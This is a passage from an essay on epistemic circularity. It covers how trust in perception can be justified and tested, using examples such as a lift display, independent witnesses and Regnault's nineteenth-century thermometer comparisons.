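Someone might object that no other method can test some beliefs, such as the belief that something is blue. Fleisher answers that people can compare what they see with what others tell them, which is how some people discover that they are colour-blind. It is harder to explain how the testing gets started. When an infant first compares sight with touch, neither has passed a test, so neither can yet give the infant a justified belief. Under Fleisher's condition, their agreement still counts if both are in fact reliable. But two methods with a common fault could agree just as often, and the infant could not tell them from reliable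 ones.

Fleisher accepts that some circularity remains, since people can test their methods only by using their other methods, and that a person may be unable to tell from the inside whether their methods have passed these tests. His condition improves on simple reliabilism because it requires people to have exposed a method to possible failure. But the condition is still externalist, so it will not satisfy someone like Fumerton, who wants reasons accessible to the believer.

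### Choosing between sources

If externalists are right, people can be justified in trusting perception without an outside check on it, even if they could never answer a determined sceptic. A child, similarly, may know that there is a dog in the room without being able to explain how. In that case, pointing out that every argument for R relies on perception is not enough to refute R, or even to show that it is unjustified.

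Reliabilism is much less useful to someone who has yet to decide what to trust. Suppose a car has two fuel gauges, and one reads "full" while the other reads "quarter". A driver who checked either gauge by Roxanne's method would give it a perfect score. Reliabilism implies that the driver's belief will be justified if they follow the working gauge, but they cannot act on this without knowing which one works. They could find out with a dipstick, or by filling the tank and seeing how much fuel it takes.

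People can't check perception as a whole independently, the way a driver can check a gauge with a dipstick. They also have no other way of finding out what is in the garden, so they have to decide how far to trust perception. A reliabilist will say that this depends on how reliable perception really is, but that is what they were trying to find out. Barnett's rule for gauges is more definite: a driver should trust each gauge exactly as much as they expect it to be right. But the driver needs some expectation before taking the first reading, and the rule doesn't specify where it should come from.

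## Where could the first measure of trust come from?

A driver needs some expectation about a fuel gauge before taking the first reading, and people likewise need some initial trust in their own senses. The Pyrrhonian sceptics of the ancient world argued that nobody can properly acquire it. Their argument is the problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as two claims:

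1. People can know that a belief from a source is true only if they first know that the source is reliable.
2. People can know that a source is reliable only if they first know that some of its beliefs are true.

Together, these claims leave nowhere to start. A person must know that their eyes are reliable before they can know that there is a goldfinch outside. But they must first know that some of the things they have seen were really there, and they can't know that without already knowing that their eyes are reliable. Turning to touch would only postpone the problem, as in Sosna's example.

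Externalists avoid the problem by rejecting claim 1, since they think a source only has to be reliable. Most other answers involve rejecting claim 2. On these views, people can have some justification for R, the claim that perception is reliable, or at least a right to rely on it, without first collecting a list of perceptual successes. If the minimizing principle covers presuppositions, these answers also determine how much perceptual checks can contribute.

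### Reid's first principles

Reid held that the reliability of our natural faculties is a first principle, which needs no argument. He called first principles self-evident, meaning that people believe them as soon as they understand them. If the claim that perception is reliable is as secure as an axiom of geometry, the minimizing principle hardly restricts what perception can justify.

Alston thinks Reid conflated several things. Reid's examples are mostly particular beliefs, such as a man's belief that he is in pain. A particular belief can be obvious without argument even if the general claim that its source is reliable is not. Perceptual beliefs also aren't self-evident in Reid's sense. Someone in a windowless room can understand the sentence "there is a tree in front of me" without finding it obvious. It becomes obvious only when they see a tree, and no single experience could make R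 obvious in the same way.

Reid also listed signs by which people can recognise a first principle. Nearly everyone accepts it, people cannot help accepting it, they could not live without it, and they accept it before they are old enough to have learned it. But people discover all this by observing one another, so the signs cannot prove R without circularity. Reid mostly denied that he was offering a proof.

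Reid had a better argument against sceptics who trust reason but not the senses. He wrote that both faculties came "out of the same shop", so there is no reason to trust one more than the other. Alston develops this into a dilemma. A sceptic who trusts no faculty cannot argue, and one who trusts only some of them cannot justify the choice without circularity. But a sceptic could reply that the argument is only meant to show people who trust reason that they have no grounds for trusting their senses. Faculties with the same origin can also differ in reliability.

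Alston draws a more modest lesson from Reid. People could not give a non-circular proof of R even if their senses were perfect, so the lack of one is no reason to suspect the senses. It is as uninformative as a man's claim to be honest, which he would make whether or not it was true. The argument defends whatever trust people already have in their senses, but it does not establish how much they should have.

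Bergmann, a modern successor of Reid, argues that some sources must be able to justify beliefs before anyone has verified them, since otherwise nobody could form a first justified belief. On a Reidian view, people also know directly, through common sense, that their faculties are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes knowledge of reliability even easier to get than a track record does. If a disciple cannot learn that a guru is reliable by checking some of his statements against others, it is hard to see how the disciple could learn it by taking the guru's word for it.

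### Wright's entitlement

Wright concedes to the sceptic that people have no evidence for their most basic presuppositions, but he argues that they can still have a right to rely on them. In his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies 2004), he imagines counting the books on a shelf and getting 26. He relies on his eyes, his memory, and the books not appearing or disappearing while he counts. He could check some of these things, but every check would have presuppositions of its own. Someone who has their eyes tested, for example, still relies on them to read the optician's report.

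Wright compares an investigation to a bicycle ride, in which the rider trusts the steering and the road surface without inspecting them. He proposes that people are entitled to trust a presupposition of a worthwhile investigation when two conditions hold:

- They have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
- Any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

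Wright therefore suggests replacing the minimizing principle with a version on which the justification an investigation provides is limited only by presuppositions that the person has a specific reason to doubt. If the lights flickered while he was counting the books, his answer is no better justified than his belief that he could see them properly. If nothing unusual happened, that belief doesn't limit how well justified his answer is, although he has no evidence that his eyesight was working.

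The obvious objection is that a risk can exist even when no one has a specific reason to suspect it. If one bicycle in a hundred has faulty steering, a rider who has noticed nothing wrong still runs a risk of about one in a hundred.

### The leaching problem

Wright raised a version of this objection himself. If people merely take their most basic presuppositions for granted, he asked, what stops this weakness from rising through everything built on them, like damp through a wall? Philosophers call this the leaching problem. Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, set it out in terms of risk. Suppose you seem to see your hand:

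1. You have no evidence that there is a material world, so you run a significant risk of error in accepting that there is one.
2. You cannot have a hand unless there is a material world, so you run a significant risk in accepting that you have a hand.
3. You cannot know something if you run a significant risk of error in accepting it.
4. Therefore, you do not know that you have a hand.

In 2004 Wright rejected step 2. He argued that if there is in fact a material world and your eyes are working, you know that you have a hand. The risk affects only the further claim that you know it, which you are entitled to make but cannot know to be true. This is close to the externalist's reply and disappoints for the same reason, which is that whether you know depends on facts you have to take on trust.

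Moretti has since revived the problem using the result behind Roger White's objection to dogmatism. Let D be the hypothesis that there is no material world and a demon is making you seem to see a hand. D predicts the experience you are having. Suppose that beforehand D had a probability of 0.2 and the experience had a probability of 0.5. Once you have the experience, the probability of D rises to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The probability that you have a hand can then be at most 0.6, although you began with a confidence of 0.8 that there was no such demon. In general,

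P(you have a hand, given the experience) < P(D is false)

as long as D was not certainly false and the experience was not certain to occur. So your confidence that you have a hand, based on this experience, must be lower than your earlier confidence that no demon was deceiving you in this way. This is a limit much like the one the minimizing principle sets, but it follows from probability theory alone. It also applies to the belief about the hand itself, and not only to the claim to know it, so Wright's earlier answer no longer helps.

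The result still applies only to hypotheses that predict the experience, and the bare claim that your senses are unreliable does not predict it.

Moretti and Wright consider the reply that an entitlement is a right to treat something as certain. If people may give D a probability of zero, White's result no longer applies. This may be acceptable for demons, but it is a poor way to treat R. Ordinary updating can never lower a probability of 1, whatever a person observes. People sometimes discover that their eyes are failing, so they should not be certain beforehand that their eyes are good.

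Duncan Pritchard instead proposes measuring the risk in accepting a belief by how different the world would have to be for the belief to be false. If there is a material world much like the one we seem to see, a world without matter is very different from ours, so we run little risk in ruling it out. But a sceptic will say that this assumes the world is as it seems.

The leaching argument above assumes that having a hand implies that there is a material world. *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* argues that the problem does not essentially depend on closure, the principle that people are justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs. If so, Wright could not avoid the problem by giving up closure. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* (2016) concludes that the most stable version of his view has no response to the strongest form of leaching.

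Wright also faces the opposite difficulty, called the alchemy problem. Someone who is merely entitled to accept that there is a material world can look at their hand, become justified in believing that it is there, and deduce that there is a material world. *On Epistemic Alchemy* argues that Wright's view makes it too easy to turn an entitlement into justification this way. Wright answers that the justification does not transmit to the conclusion. But if entitlement is a different kind of support from evidence, it is unclear why having an entitlement should prevent a person from gaining evidence.

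### Trusting the senses before using them

Cohen, who posed the problem of easy knowledge, later argued that people can have a priori justification for thinking their senses reliable. Wedgwood has defended a similar argument. Someone with their eyes shut could reason as follows:

1. Suppose that a card looks red.
2. On that supposition, it is reasonable to infer that the card is red.
3. So, without supposing anything, if the card looks red, it is red.
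4. The same reasoning works for other cards and other colours, so colour vision is generally reliable.

None of these steps uses a perceptual belief, so the reasoner doesn't need a list of successes. How well the conclusion is justified depends on how strongly a card's looking red supports its being red.

Probability theory partly supports Cohen. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the card will look red, and that a person would be 0.95 confident that it was red if it did. The chance that it will look red without being red is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. Before looking, the person should therefore be 0.975 confident that if the card looks red, it is red. Anyone who will trust their eyes when they open them must, to be consistent, already be confident that their eyes will not mislead them. But someone who will distrust their eyes can be just as consistent.

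It seems strange that a person could learn with their eyes shut that they see well. The argument is also rule-circular, since step 2 uses the inference from looks to colours that the argument is meant to support. In the same way, a tea-leaf reader could suppose that the leaves predict rain, infer that it will rain, and conclude that tea leaves are reliable. Cohen and Wedgwood can answer that only the inference from looks is rational, but they then need to explain why. Brian Weatherson objects to the method itself, arguing that even good inferences can lead to implausible results inside a supposition if they go beyond the evidence.

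### Methods people cannot do without

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined a blind man lost in the mountains who finds a path with his stick. The path might lead over a cliff, but following it is his only chance of getting home, so it is reasonable to follow it. Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, think that people are in a similar position with perception, memory and basic forms of inference. They hold that people are justified in using a basic method if it meets two conditions for some project that rationality requires, such as making sense of the world or deciding what to do:

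- It is possible to succeed in the project by using the method.
- It is impossible to succeed in the project if the method does not work.

Perception plausibly meets both conditions, but wishful thinking does not, because people can explain the world well even if their wishes are no guide to it.

Enoch and Schechter's account does not require people to believe that the method is reliable, so young children can be justified in using it. The account justifies people in using perception but does not justify R. Anyone who accepts the account must deny that people need justification for their presuppositions, since people may have no justification for R when they begin using perception.

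One might object that this is only a practical reason. The blind man should follow the path, but he should not be confident that it leads home. Enoch and Schechter agree about the blind man, but they think people who use a method they cannot do without are believing responsibly, which is different from believing for a practical reason such as a bribe. They have a point, because a bribe rewards a belief even if it is false, while an attempt to explain the world succeeds only if the explanations are true. But needing a method does not make it more likely to work. People would need perception just as much if it had a one in ten chance of being reliable as if it had nine in ten, so they cannot use that need to decide how confident to be.

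Wright considers Reichenbach's related argument for induction. If nature is regular, induction is the best way to predict it, and if nature is not regular, no other method will do better. Either way, we lose nothing by relying on induction. Wright points out that some other method might happen to do better in an irregular world. A person could also accept the argument and still be pessimistic about induction. Similarly, someone can decide to act as if their eyes work, but if they are undecided about whether their eyes do work, they cannot rationally conclude from seeing snow that it is snowing.

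In 1993 Alston argued on practical grounds that it is rational for people to keep using their existing ways of forming beliefs. They cannot investigate anything without some way of forming beliefs, the ways they already have are deeply rooted and very hard to abandon, and nobody could give a non-circular defence of a replacement either. A sceptic can agree that it is sensible to go on forming perceptual beliefs and still deny that those beliefs are justified. Alston had given up the argument by 2005.

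### Self-trust

The American philosopher Richard Foley accepts that nobody can guarantee their own reliability without begging the question. He thinks all inquiry requires some trust in oneself, and that this trust is reasonable unless one's own evidence counts against it. People can still make sure their beliefs would survive their own most careful criticism. Foley adds that anyone who trusts their own faculties has reason to give other people some trust, because their faculties are much the same.

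Keith Lehrer, another American philosopher, makes self-trust a premise. Mattey (2002), in *Internal Coherence and Personal Justification*, sets out his argument, which a farmer looking at a field could use like this:

1. I am trustworthy in what I accept when I am trying to accept only what is true.
2. I accept that there is a sheep in the field.
3. So I am trustworthy in accepting this.
4. If I am trustworthy in accepting something, it is reasonable for me to accept it.
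5. So it is reasonable for me to accept that there is a sheep in the field.

The farmer also accepts that they are trustworthy, so they can repeat the argument with this as the second premise and conclude that it is reasonable to trust themselves. Lehrer, following Reid, compares this to a light that makes itself visible along with everything else. He admits that the argument would beg the question against a sceptic. He says its purpose is to explain why it is reasonable to trust oneself, and he thinks this kind of circularity can be virtuous in an explanation.

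Mattey is not convinced that anything here explains itself. The solubility of salt explains why salt disappears in water, but not why salt is soluble. Explaining that takes an account of the molecules involved. Similarly, explaining why a person is trustworthy would take an account of how their mind handles information.

Trustworthiness also differs from reliability. Lehrer uses "trustworthiness" to mean a capacity to pursue the truth well, which includes correcting oneself and learning from others. He allows that someone could be trustworthy in this sense and still be deceived through no fault of their own. So even if the farmer's self-trust is reasonable, it does not follow that R is true.

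### Beliefs that support one another

Both claims in the problem of the criterion contain the word "first." If neither knowing that a source is reliable nor knowing what it reveals has to come first, people might acquire both kinds of knowledge together. Coherentists take this view.

Sosa rejects claim 1 for animal knowledge, which needs only reliable eyes. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of why one's eyes can be trusted, but people can build this view from animal knowledge. On his account, the circle is harmless because animal knowledge depends on the eyes being reliable, not on the person's view that they are.

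Cohen and Van Cleve's objection about Roxanne applies to both answers. Under either one, she takes the same easy steps, described differently, and still ends up knowing that her gauge is reliable without having tested it.

Matthias Steup explains in more detail how the two kinds of justification could arise together. He agrees with the sceptic that perception can justify a belief only if the person has evidence that perception is reliable, and that they can have this evidence only if perception justifies beliefs. But he points out that two things can exist even if each depends on the other. For example, sea anemones protect clownfish from predators and clownfish feed anemones with their droppings, but neither came first because they evolved together.

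Steup thinks something similar happens in infancy. A baby sees things that it can also touch, hear and taste, and gradually builds memories of its senses confirming one another. These memories are evidence that perception is reliable. The baby does not need to form any belief about reliability, so Steup avoids a regress of such beliefs.

The clownfish comparison shows that mutual dependence is possible, but also suggests a limit. Clownfish eat plankton and anemones catch prey, and the pair would starve if they had only each other to live on. Likewise, beliefs that support one another need some support from elsewhere. In Steup's story, that support comes from the agreement between the baby's senses, which might have disagreed. That makes the baby better off than Roxanne, whose beliefs about the tank could not have disagreed with the gauge. Steup leaves open whether using the senses to gather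 evidence of their reliability is a harmless form of epistemic circularity or avoids it altogether.

### Examining a mind with that mind

The American AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the question "Should I trust my brain?" much like any other question about how well something works. He looks at which problems his brain handles well and how it came to exist. He has a specific reason to doubt it, because it evolved on the savanna and not to do mathematics. But natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that expected the opposite of whatever usually happened. He uses his brain to work all this out and sees no alternative, since his brain would also have to make any decision to trust a computer program instead.

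Yudkowsky distinguishes using induction to assess one's inductive habits from assuming that induction works. Suppose two claims are written on a sheet of paper, that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Anyone who assumes the first claim will accept the second, but nothing about helium affected what was written, so the second could be true only by luck. Someone who examines their own brain asks how it could have come to get things right, and they might not like the answer.

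Alston makes a similar point about Reid. A person might have remembered learning that their memory was bad, or scientists might have discovered that perceptual beliefs have no regular connection with what people perceive. Neither has happened, so using our faculties has at least not shown them to be unreliable. Alston does not think this proves that they are reliable. But if such a discovery would have made people less confident, its absence should make them slightly more confident.

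Yudkowsky accepts that evidence alone cannot determine where people should start. Suppose two people see nine balls drawn from an urn without replacement, three red and six white. If the first person began by thinking that every proportion of red was equally likely, the chance they should give to the next ball being red is 4/11. If the second knew that the urn began with ten balls of each colour, they should put the chance at 7/11, because seven of the eleven remaining balls are red.

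Yudkowsky also imagines minds that, like the gambler, expect whatever has happened most often to stop happening. The evolutionary story explains why we are unlikely to be such minds, but it relies on induction. Yudkowsky accepts this too. He wants to get things right, not to convince a listener with no assumptions, such as a rock, which he thinks no argument could convince.

His view therefore gives R no justification in advance. People start with whatever trust they have and use it to look for faults. If the minimizing principle covers presuppositions, any conclusion they reach about their minds is still only as well justified as their trust in those minds. But they can find out that some of their faculties deserve less trust than others.

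### Equal sincerity, unequal faculties

Suppose Al, the fortune teller, grew up in a town where everyone consults crystal balls. He trusts his ball as sincerely as other people trust their eyes, but it is no better than guessing.

On several of these views, Al may be reasonable. Gazing is deeply rooted in his town, so Alston's practical argument seems to support continuing it. Foley would ask only whether Al's beliefs survive Al's own criticism, and in a town of gazers they might. If Al seems to remember that the ball has usually been right, Steup may have to count this as evidence that the ball is reliable.

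Sosa would deny that Al knows anything through the ball, however well his beliefs fit together, because the ball is not reliable. Cohen and Wedgwood would say that the inference from what the ball shows to what will happen is not rational. Both verdicts seem correct, but Al could say the same about people who trust their eyes. Reid could add that trust in crystal balls is not part of human nature, since most people do without it.

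Al's eyesight matters more to the other views. He can check the ball by seeing whether its predictions come true. This doesn't rely on anything less secure than the ball, so Wright's second condition fails. Enoch and Schechter would say he can make sense of the world without the ball. Yudkowsky would ask how a ball could come to show the future, and Al has no good answer.

These replies work because Al has other faculties. Suppose instead that someone's memory has always been bad without their noticing. They cannot make sense of the world without memory, and any attempt to check their memory as a whole would rely on it. If they have no reason to doubt it, then under Wright's conditions they are as entitled to trust their memory as someone whose memory is good.

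## Can a test confirm reliability without assuming it?

Someone who has never questioned their bad memory can still get evidence against it. Suppose they clearly remember leaving their keys in the kitchen and, an hour later, clearly remember leaving them in the hall instead. They do not need to know which memory is right to see that at least one of them is wrong. If their memories rarely conflicted, they would have some evidence that their memory is good, because a bad memory would probably have produced more conflicts.

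This reasoning treats reliability as a hypothesis. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji defended it in "Self-Dependent Justification Without Circularity" (2000). Harold Brown had argued a few years earlier that a way of forming beliefs can sometimes support its own reliability even though the support is circular. Shogenji argues that in many such cases the support is not circular and works like any other evidence for a hypothesis.

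The premises of Alston's track-record argument are that certain perceptual beliefs were true, which presupposes R, the claim that perception is reliable. Shogenji needs only the premise that perception produced certain results. For example, an observer can know by introspection that there seemed to be a goldfinch at the window, and that there still seemed to be one when they looked again, even if there was no bird. The two looks would probably match if the observer's eyes were reliable and would be less likely to match if they were not, so the match supports R.

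Shogenji later compared this to proof by contradiction, in which one supposes that a claim is false and shows that this conflicts with the premises. Here the observer supposes that perception is unreliable and finds that the evidence makes that supposition less probable, without ruling it out.

If this is right, someone can accept the minimizing principle for presuppositions as well as premises and still think that a perceptual test can raise their justification for R. The principle limits an argument by what it depends on, and this argument does not depend on R.

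### How much a result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest when stated in odds, where a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1:

odds of reliability after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if the source is reliable ÷ chance of this result if it is not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a result is four times as likely from a reliable source as from an unreliable one, it turns odds of 1 to 1 into odds of 4 to 1. If the result is equally likely either way, as with the man's claim to be honest, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

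For a fuller example, imagine an engineer in a ten-storey building where the lift has stopped between inspections. The engineer cannot see the lift, but a display in the lobby shows which floor it is on. There are three possibilities:

- The display is reliable. Each reading is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine floors.
- The display is random, so it is equally likely to show any of the ten floors.
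- The display is stuck on one wrong floor.

The engineer first gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The table shows how likely each of four results would be under each hypothesis, and how confident the engineer should be after each result.

| | Reliable | Random | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the display passes when checked against itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
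| Confidence afterwards | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that two readings agree | 0.811 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Confidence afterwards | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Chance of agreement with an independent caretaker | 0.722 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Confidence afterwards | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Chance of agreement with a caretaker who may be copying | 0.861 | 0.55 | 0.511 |
| Confidence afterwards | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

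In the first test, the engineer checks the display the way Roxanne checked her fuel gauge. The display would pass whichever of the three hypotheses were true, so the engineer learns nothing.

In the next test, the engineer reads the display twice while the lift stays where it is, and sees the same floor both times. A reliable display would do this if both readings were right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both showed the same wrong floor (about 0.001), for a total of 0.811. A random display would repeat itself one time in ten, and a stuck display always would. The engineer multiplies each of these chances by the starting probability of that kind of display, which gives 0.406, 0.025 and 0.25, then divides each result by their total, 0.681, to get the new probabilities.

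This test uses only the display, yet the display could have failed it. If the two readings had disagreed, the probability that the display was reliable would have fallen to 0.30. Because they agreed, the engineer can nearly rule out a random display. But a stuck display has become more likely, since its two readings were certain to agree.

Further repetition makes this worse. If ten readings in a row agree, the probability that the display is reliable falls to 0.41, below where it started. A display that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten readings, so ten matching readings are more likely to come from a stuck display than from a reliable one. A single different reading would have ruled out a stuck display.

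### An independent check

The engineer can test for a stuck display by asking someone else. Suppose a caretaker on the upper floors is right about the lift's position 80% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other floors. The caretaker names the same floor as the display. If the display is stuck on a wrong floor, the probability that the caretaker would name that floor too is 0.2 ÷ 9, or 0.022. Agreement therefore raises the probability that the display is reliable from 0.5 to 0.92.

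This works only if the caretaker's mistakes have different causes from the display's. Titelbaum complains that philosophers who tell Roxanne to check her fuel gauge independently, for example with a dipstick, say very little about what "independent" means. The lift example suggests that two sources are independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely, whatever the true answer is and whichever hypothesis about each source is correct. This independence allows the engineer to multiply their probabilities.

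Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the caretaker is reading a second screen wired to the same display instead of looking at the lift. A caretaker who reads that screen will agree with the display whether or not it works. Agreement now raises the probability that the display is reliable to only 0.62.

This figure is still higher than the probability that the caretaker is independent, which was 0.5 before the test and is 0.28 after it. The probability falls because copying would produce agreement. The engineer is therefore more confident in the conclusion than in a presupposition of the argument for it. Like the case of the handouts, this counts against the total reading of the minimizing principle.

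The contribution reading, which limits only what a single argument can give, survives. The figure of 0.62 has two parts:

- There is a 0.26 chance that the caretaker is independent and the display is reliable.
- There is a 0.36 chance that the caretaker is copying and the display is reliable anyway.

Only the first part depends on the caretaker being independent, and it cannot exceed the 0.28 chance that this is so. If the caretaker is copying, the report leaves the engineer's confidence unchanged. Doubt about independence also makes the argument much weaker, because the caretaker's agreement now raises the engineer's confidence by only 0.12, compared with 0.42 when independence was certain.

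### Witnesses who agree

One might object that the engineer had to know the caretaker was right 80% of the time. If the engineer needed another trusted source to learn this, the test would only have postponed the problem.

But the engineer doesn't have to trust either source in advance. Suppose she knows as little about the caretaker as about the display. The caretaker has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, a 0.25 chance of guessing at random, and a 0.25 chance of being fixed on some wrong floor. If the two sources are independent and name the same floor, each becomes 0.85 likely to be reliable. Two unreliable sources could agree only by coincidence, which is unlikely with ten floors to choose from. With only two floors, agreement would raise the probability from 0.5 to just 0.55.

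The American philosopher C. I. Lewis described this effect in 1946. He imagined several witnesses, none of them very reliable, who tell the same story without having spoken to one another. Each report may be weak evidence alone, but their agreement can make the story highly probable. For example, suppose five witnesses are each right about the lift only 20% of the time, when guessing would be right 10% of the time. If all five independently name the same floor, and all floors were equally likely beforehand, they have about an 87% chance of being right.

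BonJour went further in the 1980s and claimed that agreement could do this even if the reports had no credibility individually. Erik Olsson showed that this is wrong for independent witnesses. A witness is equally likely to give a report with no credibility whether it is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios still gives 1. If five people guess blindly and all say "floor 7", their agreement is a remarkable coincidence but not evidence about the lift.

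Coherentists who want to justify R by how well perceptual beliefs fit together therefore need those beliefs to have some credibility first, though perhaps not much. Suppose a source has a 1% chance of being reliable and otherwise answers at random. Each agreement with the independent caretaker about a new position of the lift multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by about 7. After three agreements, it is 79% likely to be reliable.

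In work published in 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied witnesses and instruments whose reliability is uncertain. When such witnesses agree, their agreement supports both what they said and the claim that they are reliable. Surprisingly, this means that consulting the same instrument again can sometimes be better than consulting a separate one.

Suppose the lift's display has a 0.3 chance of being reliable and is otherwise random. If it shows the same floor twice, there is a 0.80 chance that the floor is correct. If two separate displays of this kind show the same floor, the chance is only 0.70. The repeated reading is better here because it gives the engineer strong and badly needed evidence that the display is not random.

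The result reverses if the display might also be stuck. If the remaining 0.7 probability is split equally between a random display and one stuck on a wrong floor, two readings from one display give a 0.39 chance that the displayed floor is correct, while readings from two separate displays give 0.63. Whether it is better to repeat a test or find a different one therefore depends on which kind of fault is more likely.

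Olsson and, separately, Bovens and Hartmann also proved that no general measure of how well reports fit together can guarantee that a better-fitting set is more likely to be true, even when other things are equal. So to judge whether a person's beliefs are likely to be true, one has to know both that they agree and how they could have come to agree if they were false.

### Shared errors

Sources that look separate may share a fault. Suppose the display and the caretaker are as doubtful as before, but both rely on an old plan that numbers the floors differently, so if both are fixed on a wrong floor, it will be the same one. Given their agreement, the probability that the display is reliable is then 0.69 instead of 0.85. A similar fault can affect colleagues who learned from the same textbook, or an AI model that grades the answers of another model trained on much the same text.

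Human faculties are independent in some respects but not in others. An eye disease does not affect the fingertips, so someone who sees a brick wall and then feels it has good evidence that their eyes have not misled them about the wall. But a dream can supply both the sight and the feel of a wall, so their agreement is not evidence that the person is awake.

It is also hard to tell whether two sources are independent. One way is to see whether they tend to make the same mistakes, but identifying the mistakes requires a third source. Another is to choose sources that work so differently that few faults could affect both. For example, a caretaker who listens to the lift machinery is a better check than one who looks at a screen.

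### Regnault and the thermometers

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang's history of how temperature became measurable, describes how scientists had to test thermometers without a trusted standard. A mercury thermometer shows how far the mercury has expanded, so to read a temperature from it, people need to know how mercury expands with temperature. To test this, scientists would have had to compare the expansion with the true temperature, but they needed a trustworthy thermometer to find the true temperature.

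The choice of liquid made a large difference to a thermometer's readings. Instrument makers marked where each thermometer stood at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the space between into equal degrees. According to figures from Chang's book in the NYU lecture slides *Inventing Temperature*, when a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. All three agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers marked them that way, so their agreement there is no more informative than the perfect score Roxanne gave her gauge.

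Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tested thermometer liquids in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale water boiled at 80 degrees, so he reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should make a mixture at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6 in this mixture, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best liquid.

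De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton's theory of heat implied that mixtures of hot and cold water were hotter than De Luc calculated, and the mineralogist René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Nobody could tell who was right without a thermometer they already trusted. De Luc's test therefore relied on an assumption about as doubtful as the claim he was testing.

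In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were made. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) explains that he called this property comparability and did not try to prove that any thermometer gave the true temperature. If two mercury thermometers give different temperatures for the same oil bath, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true temperature. The person with two conflicting memories of where they left their keys can reason in the same way.

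Mercury thermometers failed the test because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. The difference would have been easy to miss at everyday temperatures. According to *High Temperatures*, an early handbook on measuring heat, Regnault's mercury thermometers never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees between freezing and boiling.

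Air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of trapped air, did much better. When Regnault compared two that contained air at different densities, their readings differed by 0.17 degrees at about 156°C and by 0.29 degrees at about 340°C. But a thermometer filled with a sulphur gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at around 320°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

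Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside the air thermometer, to find the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. He had just discredited mercury, but NYU lists several reasons why this use was legitimate. The tubes held very little air, and mercury thermometers were fairly accurate at the low temperatures there. Regnault was also testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them. A large error from the mercury could have shown up as disagreement between the air thermometers, unless it affected both equally.

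Regnault's test did not rely on De Luc's theory of heat, but because it assumed so little, it might not have singled out one type of thermometer. Every type might have failed. Or several types might have passed, with thermometers of the same type agreeing with each other but not with those of other types, and comparability would have given no reason to choose between them.

### What Regnault's test could not show

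Testing for comparability is like reading the lift display twice. It can expose instruments that vary for irrelevant reasons, but not a fault that all instruments of one type share. If air expanded unevenly with temperature, all air thermometers could be wrong by the same amount and still agree. According to NYU slides on a later chapter of Chang's book, Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly, and his comparisons stopped at about 340°C.

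Comparing different gases gave a partly independent check. *High Temperatures* reports that thermometers filled with hydrogen and carbon dioxide stayed within about 0.2 degrees of an air thermometer. Regnault thought differences this small could be due to experimental error. But in the 1880s Pierre Chappuis, using much more precise instruments, found that the gases differed systematically. At 50°C, a nitrogen thermometer differed from a hydrogen one by about 0.01 degrees and from a carbon dioxide one by about 0.06. Some of the agreement Regnault found was therefore due to the limits of his measurements.

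All these instruments also relied on the same fixed points, which were less stable than they seemed. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and Granados Mateo reports that the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Thermometers calibrated in such water would have agreed with one another, but their scales would all have been wrong. Scientists eventually got a more stable reference point by using the steam above boiling water at a standard pressure instead of the water itself.

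A better check on air thermometers came from theory. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in terms of how an ideal heat engine would work, so the definition did not depend on how any particular substance expands. He and James Joule then did experiments that helped connect this definition to real gas thermometers. *T Falls Apart* (2023) gives the resulting corrections at 1000°C as only about 0.6 degrees for an air thermometer kept at constant volume and about 1.2 degrees for one kept at constant pressure. Air thermometers were very nearly right, although Regnault's own test could not have shown it.

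Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they cannot fully justify, investigate with it, and then correct it using what they find. Thomson and Joule also had to use thermometers, but the corrections could have been large, or different methods could have led to different answers. That is a reason to think the process is not just circular.

The French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature by an electrical effect. All of them gave around −40°C. Each instrument was open to doubt, but they worked on such different principles that it would have been surprising for them all to be wrong in the same way.

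### What the tests still assume

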